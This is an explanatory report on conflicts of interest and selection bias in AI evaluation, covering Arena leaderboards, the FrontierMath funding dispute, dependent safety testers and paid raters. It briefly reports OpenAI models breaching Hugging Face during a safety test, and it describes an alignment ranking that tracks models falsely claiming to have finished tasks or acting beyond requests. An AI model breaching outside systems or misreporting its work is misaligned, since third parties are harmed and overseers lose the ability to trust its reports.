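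Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In effect, it adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the number of wins each model actually had. Two models that were never paired can still be compared if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Arena can add terms to the formula when it finds a bias. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favored both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes adding a term for each bias to keep it from affecting the models' scores.

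The formula also assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs. A developer breaks this assumption by looking at several results and publishing only the best.

How much the developer can gain depends on how noisy the scores are. When a model faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about 10 points with 1,200 votes and 6.3 with 3,000.

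### Why the best of many scores is too high

Selection bias is the upward error that arises when someone reports only the best of several noisy results. Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model under different names. Each copy has the same true score, μ, but different voters judge it on different questions, so its measured score is μ plus a random error. On average, the highest of the N scores is above μ.

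Let F(x) be the chance that a single measured score is below x. The chance that all N scores are below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The average excess is the area between the two curves:

E[best score] − μ = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The excess is positive whenever the scores contain some random error and the developer tests at least two copies. If the errors follow a bell curve, the excess is 0.56 standard errors for two copies, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27.

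| Identical copies tested | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 10 identical copies of a model looks about 15 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 27 looks about 20 points better. A 20-point error changes the predicted share of wins by only 3 percentage points, but it can move the model up several places where many models have similar scores.

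Votes cast after the developer has made its choice dilute this error, because the earlier luck has no reason to recur. If a score was b points too high after n₀ votes and Arena adds n₁ new votes, the expected excess falls to about b × n₀/(n₀ + n₁). An excess of 20 points after 1,200 votes falls to 10 after 1,200 new votes, or to 7.5 after 2,000. Arena could remove the whole excess at once by discarding the old votes, but the score would be noisier until enough new ones came in.

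Real private variants are rarely identical. Developers train them on different data or with different settings, and some are better than others. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant. The share of that lead that reflects real differences is

20² / (20² + 6.3²) ≈ 91%

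About 38 of the 42 points are real, and new votes will remove only the 4 that are luck.

Customers benefit from the 38 points if they want the same things as Arena's voters. But a voter usually sees a short exchange and may not check the facts, so a friendly tone or neat formatting can win votes. Arena adjusts its scores for style, which suggests that voters don't judge substance alone. A developer that tests 27 variants can find the one Arena's voters like most, which may not be the best at writing software or summarising contracts.

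### The 27 private variants

Selection bias on Arena became a public controversy in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues released *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removed private variants from the data it published, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had made it.

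"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Meta's tests took place shortly before it launched Llama 4.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to identify its developer. Another company's model could name Meta because it was built on Llama, and a few of the models attributed to Meta had answered only once or twice. But most had answered many times, and Arena did not dispute the count in its point-by-point reply.

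Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and would benefit if people trusted its rivals' ranks less. Others came from universities and a nonprofit institute. Arena had a reputation to defend, and its co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies". Readers can settle much of the dispute by looking at the numbers.

In March 2025 the researchers entered two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both former candidates for release. The table gives the scores with the researchers' reported margins of error.

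| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the reply doesn't address the researchers' main point, that a developer can benefit from ordinary noise. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

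The intervals for the two different versions also overlap slightly, but equally good models would end up this far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. Still, one pair isn't enough to tell how much private variants usually differ, and the study's most disputed number depends heavily on that difference.

### How much private testing adds

The first version of the paper included a simulation in which testing 20 private variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the researchers had drawn scores at random from a bell curve and taken the highest, without simulating any votes, so the result depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, using real data from the site, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

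Singh and colleagues then revised their simulation. They generated artificial votes, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them and got a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. One line in the revised version still gave 100 points for 10 variants, but it contradicts the text and the appendix and is probably left over from an earlier draft. Their abstract and slides for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where they presented the work later that year, gave no figure, so the revised estimate of about 50 points is the one to use.

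The two sides disagree less than these numbers suggest about how much luck alone can raise a score. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the researchers' appendix gives 17.7 points, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. The exact calculation for a bell curve gives 14, only a few points above Arena's 11.

Most of the 50-point gain comes from real differences between the simulated variants. A gain that large requires the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two versions makes that plausible, but a single pair is weak evidence. The researchers counted the whole gain as selection bias. Arena argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

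Arena has the better argument about the word "bias", since a score that stays high after thousands of fresh votes accurately measures what voters like. But the researchers are right that the practice can distort comparisons between companies. In another of their simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models tested several and published the best, which ranked above the only model entered by a developer with a stronger family.

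Whether that contest is fair depends on which developers knew that private testing was available. The researchers accused Arena of letting a few preferred companies test many variants under an unstated policy. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 1, 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

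Arena's published policy (LMSYS, 2024) explained how a developer could test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the score in private and withdraw the model. It left out the most important part, which was that a developer could test several variants at once. A large company in regular contact with Arena could easily learn this, but a small one relying on the website might not. The researchers found no private models from academic labs during their three months of data collection. This is evidence of unequal use, and perhaps of unequal knowledge, but not of deliberate favoritism.

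### Who gets the questions and votes

A developer whose models appear often on Arena also learns more about what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Private variants increase a developer's share of the prompts. Cohere's rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

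The researchers also measured how often Arena showed each company's models. The highest share of battles that any one model had on a single day was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for the startup Reka.

These figures probably exaggerate the differences, because they are the highest of many noisy results and a company with more models has more chances to get a high one. OpenAI's 34% comes from 100 battles on one day, just after it released GPT-4.5. Still, random error can't account for most of a tenfold gap, and Arena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It says it reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores, but reweighting leaves the difference in data unchanged.

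To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and used GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
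|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The model had become much better at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, without becoming more knowledgeable.

Arena objected that ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions graded by a model, is different from Arena, where people vote. The researchers had pointed out that rankings on the two were 98.6% correlated, but that figure came from models outside this experiment. Training on Arena data could raise a model's ArenaHard score by teaching it to give answers that GPT-4o rates highly, and human voters might not be as impressed. The original abstract described the 112% as a gain "on the arena distribution". The NeurIPS version described it as a gain on ArenaHard, which is all the experiment can support.

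The experiment suggests that a leaderboard with fresh questions is less protected from contamination than it seems. Arena users often ask the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with a large sample of one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's.

The last complaint concerned models that Arena had stopped showing. Arena officially listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones. That difference is fairly small, so the criticism that Arena gave no notice is better supported than the claim that it treated open and proprietary models unequally. Retiring models also affects the scores, because a retired model keeps a score based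 on the questions people used to ask. When the researchers simulated four models and removed one while the mix of tasks was changing, the order of the other three changed.

Arena also corrected the researchers' figure for the share of open models on the leaderboard, from 8.8% to 40.9%. The lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences restrict their use.

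### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

Users soon noticed that the downloaded model behaved differently from the one on Arena. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

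Luck in choosing among 27 variants would add 13 to 20 points, which can't explain a fall of 30 places. In the Cohere experiment, a gap of 38 points covered only nine places. The experimental version really was much better at winning votes. Arena had defended this kind of lasting difference as useful, but customers could not get the model that had earned the score.

Meta had disclosed the difference, but many readers would have seen the rank and missed the qualification. Yann LeCun's later remark that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks fits this case. The episode also shows that even if selection bias were zero, a developer might want many private tests so it could learn which style voters prefer and build a version for them.

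### What Arena changed

In its reply to the study, Arena promised to mark retired models and to state publicly that developers may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* soon permitted testing several variants. In it, LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 1. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 affair. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps those rules and adds a few details.

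| | 2024 policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several private variants | Not mentioned | Allowed, with no limit except the system's capacity |
| Scores of unpublished variants | Only the developer sees them | Only the developer sees them |
| Score based on votes from before release | No special label | "Preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes |
| Score published before the model's release | Not allowed | Allowed if the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks |
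| Released model differs from the tested one | No rule | Arena removes it until it can test it again |
| Retired models | No public list | Public list |

The "preliminary" label now applies to any model that was tested anonymously, however many variants the developer tried. In this respect, the rule is stricter than the one Arena promised in 2025. But the current policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label, or whether Arena then discards the old ones. If Arena keeps 1,200 old votes and removes the label after 2,000 new ones, more than a third of the original excess will remain.

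Arena can discard old votes. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, and gave no reason in the changelog. Discarding old votes for every model with private variants would remove the luck from the published score, but it would also widen the margins of error for a few weeks.

A developer also can't stop a test once the model is public. Arena finishes collecting votes and publishes the score, whatever it is. Before release, however, developers can still withdraw a variant at any time, and nobody else learns that it did badly. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all variants and set a strict limit on their number, as some other contests do, but Arena has done neither.

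Arena has also become less specific about sharing data. In its 2025 policy, it promised to share all the votes used for the leaderboard, but it now promises "a fraction of the data" it collects. Arena says this is enough for anyone to audit the rankings. Outsiders can use the public data to check the ranking calculations, but not to count the variants that a developer tested and dropped.

### Judging a lead without knowing the number of tests

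Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position, based on the margins of error. This helps readers recognise near-ties, but ordinary margins of error are calculated as if the score came from a single test. If the score was the best of 27 tests, the margins don't extend far enough below it.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) suggests a way to judge a lead when nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tested. Yang and Chen calculate how many variants the company could have tested and still have a statistically convincing lead. A result of 17, for example, means that the lead would still be convincing if the company had picked the best of 17 variants, but not necessarily if it had picked the best of 27.

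The gain from picking the best variant depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test, versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and the gain is smaller. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen examined, 27 related variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity may reduce the gain less on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different questions.

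Outsiders can't measure this similarity for models they have never seen, and even developers could easily get it wrong. In a family of five small models that the researchers trained, the correlation was 0.90 when all questions from two benchmarks were pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The average weights both benchmarks equally, but one has 1,319 questions and the other 14,042, so nearly all of the average's random error comes from the smaller one, where the models' mistakes were less alike. Someone who applied the pooled figure to the average would correct too little for selection.

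Yang and Chen then applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. They compared each model with the one directly below it, 394 pairs in all. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. One of the three remaining leads would no longer be convincing if the developer had picked the best of three variants.

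## Evaluators who are paid by the companies they grade

Arena decides how long a score stays "preliminary", which old votes to discard and how many private variants it has room for. The developers affected by these decisions are also its customers, an arrangement that resembles the issuer-pays model in credit ratings. Besides revenue, an evaluator can depend on the companies it grades for money to build a benchmark or for access to their models.

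A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to skew a result. Many people with such a reason still report honestly, so the conflict is not evidence that a score is false. But it does give readers less reason to take the evaluator's word for a result that nobody else can check.

### What Arena sells

When LMArena raised its first $100 million in May 2025, it promised that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust". Four months later it began selling a service called AI Evaluations. Customers get a detailed analysis of how LMArena's users judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback, and a committed delivery date. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, labs can use the service to test versions of a model before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on the site under the codename "summit".

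Visitors can still read the public leaderboard and use the models for free. LMArena said it would judge every released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and offered flexible pricing to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models.

Arena's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue is not recurring. A lab unhappy with Arena could therefore cut its spending fairly quickly.

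Angelopoulos also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models after the first stage of training. Customers buy AI Evaluations partly to improve their models, and Arena measures improvement by its users' preferences. The training experiment that Singh and colleagues ran suggests that a lab that pays to learn these preferences could climb the public ranking, even if Arena treats every lab alike and every vote is honest. A lab that can't afford the service would have less information about what users like.

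Private testing can also account for a large share of Arena's battles. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models. The others, up to 80%, may include an unreleased model whose score only its developer sees.

### Structural neutrality

Arena's founders call their defence "structural neutrality". According to *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026), they told a TechCrunch podcast that users' votes determine the scores, open-source code turns the votes into a ranking, and no company can pay to get onto the leaderboard or off it. Arena staff also watch voting patterns and mouse clicks for signs of bots and biased voters.

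TechCrunch introduced the episode by asking how a benchmark could be neutral when the companies it ranks "are also their backers", and mentioned money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Arena's announced investors are mostly venture funds, along with the University of California and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell. None of the three labs is among them, although the list for the first round ended with "and others". Unlike a shareholder, a customer has no vote in how Arena is run, but it has some power over Arena because it can take its business elsewhere.

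Structural neutrality is a good answer to the charge that Arena sells places on the leaderboard. It is a weaker answer where Arena's staff have to use their judgment, because even if the code is open, someone chose what to put into it. Staff decide, for example, how often to show a model, when to retire it, and which voter biases to correct for.

Arena is also moving into areas where more depends on such choices. In October 2026 it launched an alignment ranking, which covers whether models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute information to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Someone has to decide what counts as a false claim of completion before these can be counted. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese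 news report on the funding round. That order doesn't suggest favoritism towards paying customers, since TechCrunch had named both OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of Arena's money.

### When reputation is enough

The main counter-argument is that a leaderboard would soon lose its commercial value if people thought its rankings were for sale. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* points out that Arena's paid product uses the same voters and system as its public ranking, so both would lose value if people suspected that paying customers got better treatment.

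Some rough arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Arena's valuation is about 31 times its annualised revenue, so most of it rests on business the company has yet to do. Suppose that a scandal over a sold ranking would wipe out half of the $3.1 billion, or $1.55 billion, and that a lab would pay $10 million for the favor. Arena would come out ahead only if the chance of exposure were below

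10 / 1,550 ≈ 0.65%

Selling a rank outright would be foolish as well as dishonest, because an employee, a disappointed rival or a statistician with the public data could expose the deal. A 0.65% chance of exposure is very low for a secret that several people would have to keep.

The calculation changes for a small favor that looks like a technical decision. Suppose Arena is choosing between two reasonable ways to correct for style, and one would please a customer who spends $10 million a year. Outsiders might have a 2% chance of noticing, and because Arena could defend the choice on its merits, the damage might be only $50 million. The expected loss is then $1 million. Arena's staff might not even think of the choice as a favor. These numbers are invented, but reputation protects best against misconduct that outsiders would recognise and could prove.

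Reputation also does little to prevent practices that benefit all the large customers. If every big lab can test many private variants, none has much reason to complain, and the practice harms small developers and readers who take the scores at face value.

The only real test so far gave a mixed result. Arena changed several of its rules after Singh and colleagues criticised it in April 2025. But it announced its $100 million funding round the following month and has grown rapidly since. Investors may have reasonably judged that the complaints were about poor disclosure and unequal access, not bribery.

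Users would also need an alternative. The Next Web reported that Yupp, the only other startup with a crowdsourced service for picking models, shut down in March 2026. Other public rankings exist, but their owners have conflicts too. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* notes that Design Arena's main paying customers are the labs it ranks. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025, a ranking based on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. Scale's conflict is that it sells training data to developers.

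### Who owned FrontierMath

A company can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for AI models. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them on common online editing tools.

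On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, when most rival models scored around 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support "in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI had the questions.

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and that only a "verbal agreement" barred the company from training on them.

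Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the launch of o3.

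Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from. But by Epoch's own later account, the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, and Epoch told only some of them.

Besiroglu also cited a "hold-out set", a group of problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could verify scores independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but The Decoder quoted Glazer as saying Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

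Several readers of the LessWrong post thought the promise not to train on the problems did not address the main concern. A developer who has the questions can run every experimental version of a model on them and keep whatever changes raise the score. This tunes the model to the test without training it on any of the problems. OpenAI's competitors could not do this, because they had to wait for Epoch to grade them. This does not show that OpenAI used the problems this way, but the agreement, as Besiroglu described it, did not rule it out.

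In its defence, Epoch said it had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. Good tests are expensive. One LessWrong reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. AI companies can afford hard tests and want them, and a smaller group might never have built this one.

Branford and Kraft are much harsher, writing that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far, because a funder's access gives it an opportunity to inflate its score but doesn't show that it did. In this case, there is some evidence about whether the funder did.

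### Whether OpenAI's money and access raised its scores

Epoch had taken OpenAI's money and was doing further paid work for it when it published its own result for o3 on April 18, 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch's figure was about 10%, less than half the 25% that OpenAI had advertised.

The gap doesn't prove that the 25% was false. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time, or that the two sets of problems differed (one had 180 problems, the other 290). Glazer had argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. Even if he was right, the company had an incentive to headline the most favorable of its accurate figures.

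Epoch's result is good evidence that a paid evaluator can publish an unwelcome number. It is weaker evidence of what evaluators do without public scrutiny, because by April many people were waiting to see whether Epoch would stand up to OpenAI.

A better test comes from Tier 4, a later set of 48 even harder problems. OpenAI has 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. If having the problems helps, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28 than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports which problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once in two runs.

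| | OpenAI has the problem and solution | Epoch holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 28 | 20 |
| Solved by GPT-5 Pro | 3 | 5 |
| Share solved | 11% | 25% |

GPT-5 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, but with only eight solved problems, the difference could easily be luck. If the two groups were equally hard and access made no difference, five or more of the eight would come from the held-out group about 18% of the time. If access had doubled the model's chance of solving a problem, this would happen only about 2% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage from access, but not against a small one. This inference depends on the two groups being equally hard, and the result covers only one model from one company.

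Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned, but the benchmark's page now mentions the company's funding and its exclusive access to part of the set, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

### Vendors that sell the lessons and write the exam

Data vendors hire people to write problems, solutions and ratings, and developers buy the results to train their models. The Next Web reported that one vendor, Mercor, had annualised revenue above $1 billion, and that another, Handshake, had nearly reached that figure by April 2026. Several vendors also publish benchmarks. Scale AI helped to create Humanity's Last Exam and made SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended after abandoning SWE-bench Verified, and Datacurve made DeepSWE.

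A vendor's interest in the scores changes over time. When it launches a benchmark, it benefits from low scores because they show developers that their models are bad at something and need more training data. Later, it benefits if its customers' scores go up. It knows exactly what the test rewards, and it could sell training tasks that closely resemble the test without copying any of its questions. Scores would then rise faster than ability, and the vendor could present the increase as proof that its data works. The business creates this opportunity, but that isn't evidence that Scale or Datacurve has taken it.

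Vendors can fairly reply that they already employ the programmers and scientists who can write hard problems, and that they know from experience how graders go wrong. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are drawn from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages and come with hand-written checks of what the program does. Such checks should largely avoid the naming problems of SWE-bench Verified.

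Epoch also lists DeepSWE scores on its site, but takes them from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Someone who sees the same score in both places could easily think two organisations had measured it.

Datacurve has also audited SWE-bench Pro, which competes directly with its own product. Such an audit is useful because a rival has the skill to find faults and a good reason to spend money looking for them, while the benchmark's author would rather not find any. But every fault the rival finds also helps it sell its own product. OpenAI had a similar interest when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

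Readers can use a rival's evidence without trusting its motives. If an auditor shows that a task rejects a correct solution, anyone with the task can check. An overall error rate is harder to verify because it depends on which tasks the auditor picked and how strictly it judged them. A vendor would provide the most information by applying the same audit to its own benchmark or letting its competitor do so.

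### Testing by permission

Outside safety testers usually need to see a model before the public does, and only the developer can let them. In July 2026, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He attributed limited access and short testing windows to this dependence. Testers often share a single, capped connection to the model, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a thorough test.

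A developer can pressure a tester without paying or threatening it, by replying slowly next time or inviting someone else. Testers know this when they decide which experiments to propose and how to word their conclusions. Payments leave invoices that an evaluator can disclose, but nobody outside would learn that a developer had chosen not to invite a tester back.

The terms of access can also give the developer a say in the report, as METR disclosed about its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have legitimate reasons to ask for a right of approval, such as protecting trade secrets or withholding instructions for a dangerous experiment. But that right also lets them block embarrassing findings, unless the agreement limits it to confidential material.

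Public funding doesn't remove the problem. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need money from developers, but it still couldn't test Mythos 5.1 before release without Anthropic's permission.

Developers can get flattering reports even if every tester is completely honest. Suppose five evaluators would rate the same model on a 100-point safety scale, with a standard deviation of 4 points because some are stricter than others. If a developer knows from experience which evaluator is the most lenient and invites only that one, the published rating will on average be about 4.7 points above the average of the five. Choosing among evaluators creates the same selection bias as choosing among private model variants on a leaderboard. Developers may have good reasons for their choices, including security and the testers' expertise, but readers can't see the reports that uninvited evaluators would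 have written.

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access sometimes publish findings the developer finds unwelcome, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI had fixed that fault before the launch, so the report also reflected well on the company. It would be more revealing to know what happens when a tester finds a serious problem and the developer releases the model anyway.

No one appears to have published a direct comparison between evaluators paid by the companies they grade and evaluators who are not. Researchers would need both kinds to test the same models with the same settings. Economists have made similar comparisons between different kinds of credit-rating agency. For now, the best evidence is the handful of FrontierMath results, which concern one funder and one unusually closely watched evaluator.

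Some evaluators want to test models while developers are still training them. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests, so checking it just before launch is too late. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a safety test, which supports that view. But a tester who works inside the company for months needs far more of its cooperation than one who tests a finished model for ten days.

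## What the raters behind preference data are paid to do

People who compare AI answers for a living rarely benefit when a model scores well. They often don't know whose model they are judging, and they don't earn more if it tops a leaderboard. Their mistakes can still inflate scores, because a rater in a hurry tends to pick the answer that looks better at a glance, and developers then train the model to produce more answers like it.

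### From lab to vendor to rater

An AI developer tells a data vendor, such as Mercor, Surge AI or Scale AI, what kind of judgments it wants. The vendor recruits raters, gives them instructions, checks some of their work and delivers the results. It makes money by delivering a large volume of data that the developer accepts, whether or not the data later makes a model better.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya who took work from Mercor after losing her job to automation. An AI interviewed her, and she agreed to have monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

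Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor then offered her a job scoring real chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She was afraid this job would vanish too, so she worked until she had to sleep. One person's story can't show how common this is, but someone in her position has a strong reason to do as much work as possible while it lasts.

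Advertised pay for raters varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, found that on December 4, 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported an even higher rate for attorneys. A rater who waits days between projects earns much less over a month than these hourly rates suggest.

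### How a choice becomes a training signal

A model may produce millions of answers during training, too many for people to judge, so developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and many developers fit these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots.

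The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, but both methods rely on the raters' judgments.

Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose careful raters prefer an accurate answer to a polished but wrong one 80% of the time. If raters are careful on 60% of tasks and flip a coin on the rest, they choose the accurate answer in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of cases. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks by almost half, but the accurate answer still scores higher.

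A shared shortcut is more harmful. If the same raters choose the polished answer whenever they are in a hurry, they choose the accurate one in only 0.6 × 80% = 48% of cases. The reward model then gives the wrong answer a slightly higher score, and the chatbot learns to produce more answers like it. More judgments of the same kind would only reinforce this mistake.

The developer may not notice. If similar raters evaluate the finished chatbot under similar time pressure, they will like the same polish and score it higher.

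### What careful checking costs the rater

Suppose a vendor pays $1 for each comparison. (All the numbers here are invented.) A rater who skims both answers takes 3 minutes and completes 20 an hour. A rater who checks the facts takes 8 minutes and completes 7.5.

| | Skimming | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per comparison | 3 | 8 |
| Comparisons per hour | 20 | 7.5 |
| Earnings per hour if the vendor accepts everything | $20 | $7.50 |

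A rater who checks carefully earns $12.50 an hour less than one who skims. If the vendor accepts all the careful work, it would have to reject more than 62.5% of the skimmed work to make checking pay better. Few vendors could reject that much and still deliver on time.

The threat of losing the job is stronger. Skimming earns the rater an extra $500 over a 40-hour week. If the rater expects five more weeks of work at the skimmer's rate, dismissal would cost $4,000, so skimming pays only if it adds less than 12.5 percentage points to the weekly risk of dismissal. If the project will probably end in a week, dismissal would cost only $800, and the limit rises to 62.5 points. Vendors that cancel projects without warning therefore weaken their best means of getting careful work.

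Hourly pay removes most of raters' reason to hurry. Mercor's customer guide *Incentive Structures* recommends hourly pay, at least at first, and describes the drawbacks of the alternatives.

| Way of paying | What the rater has reason to do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per task | Finish quickly and choose short, easy tasks | Shortcuts, and too few hard examples |
| Hourly wage | Take as long as the vendor allows | Higher cost per task |
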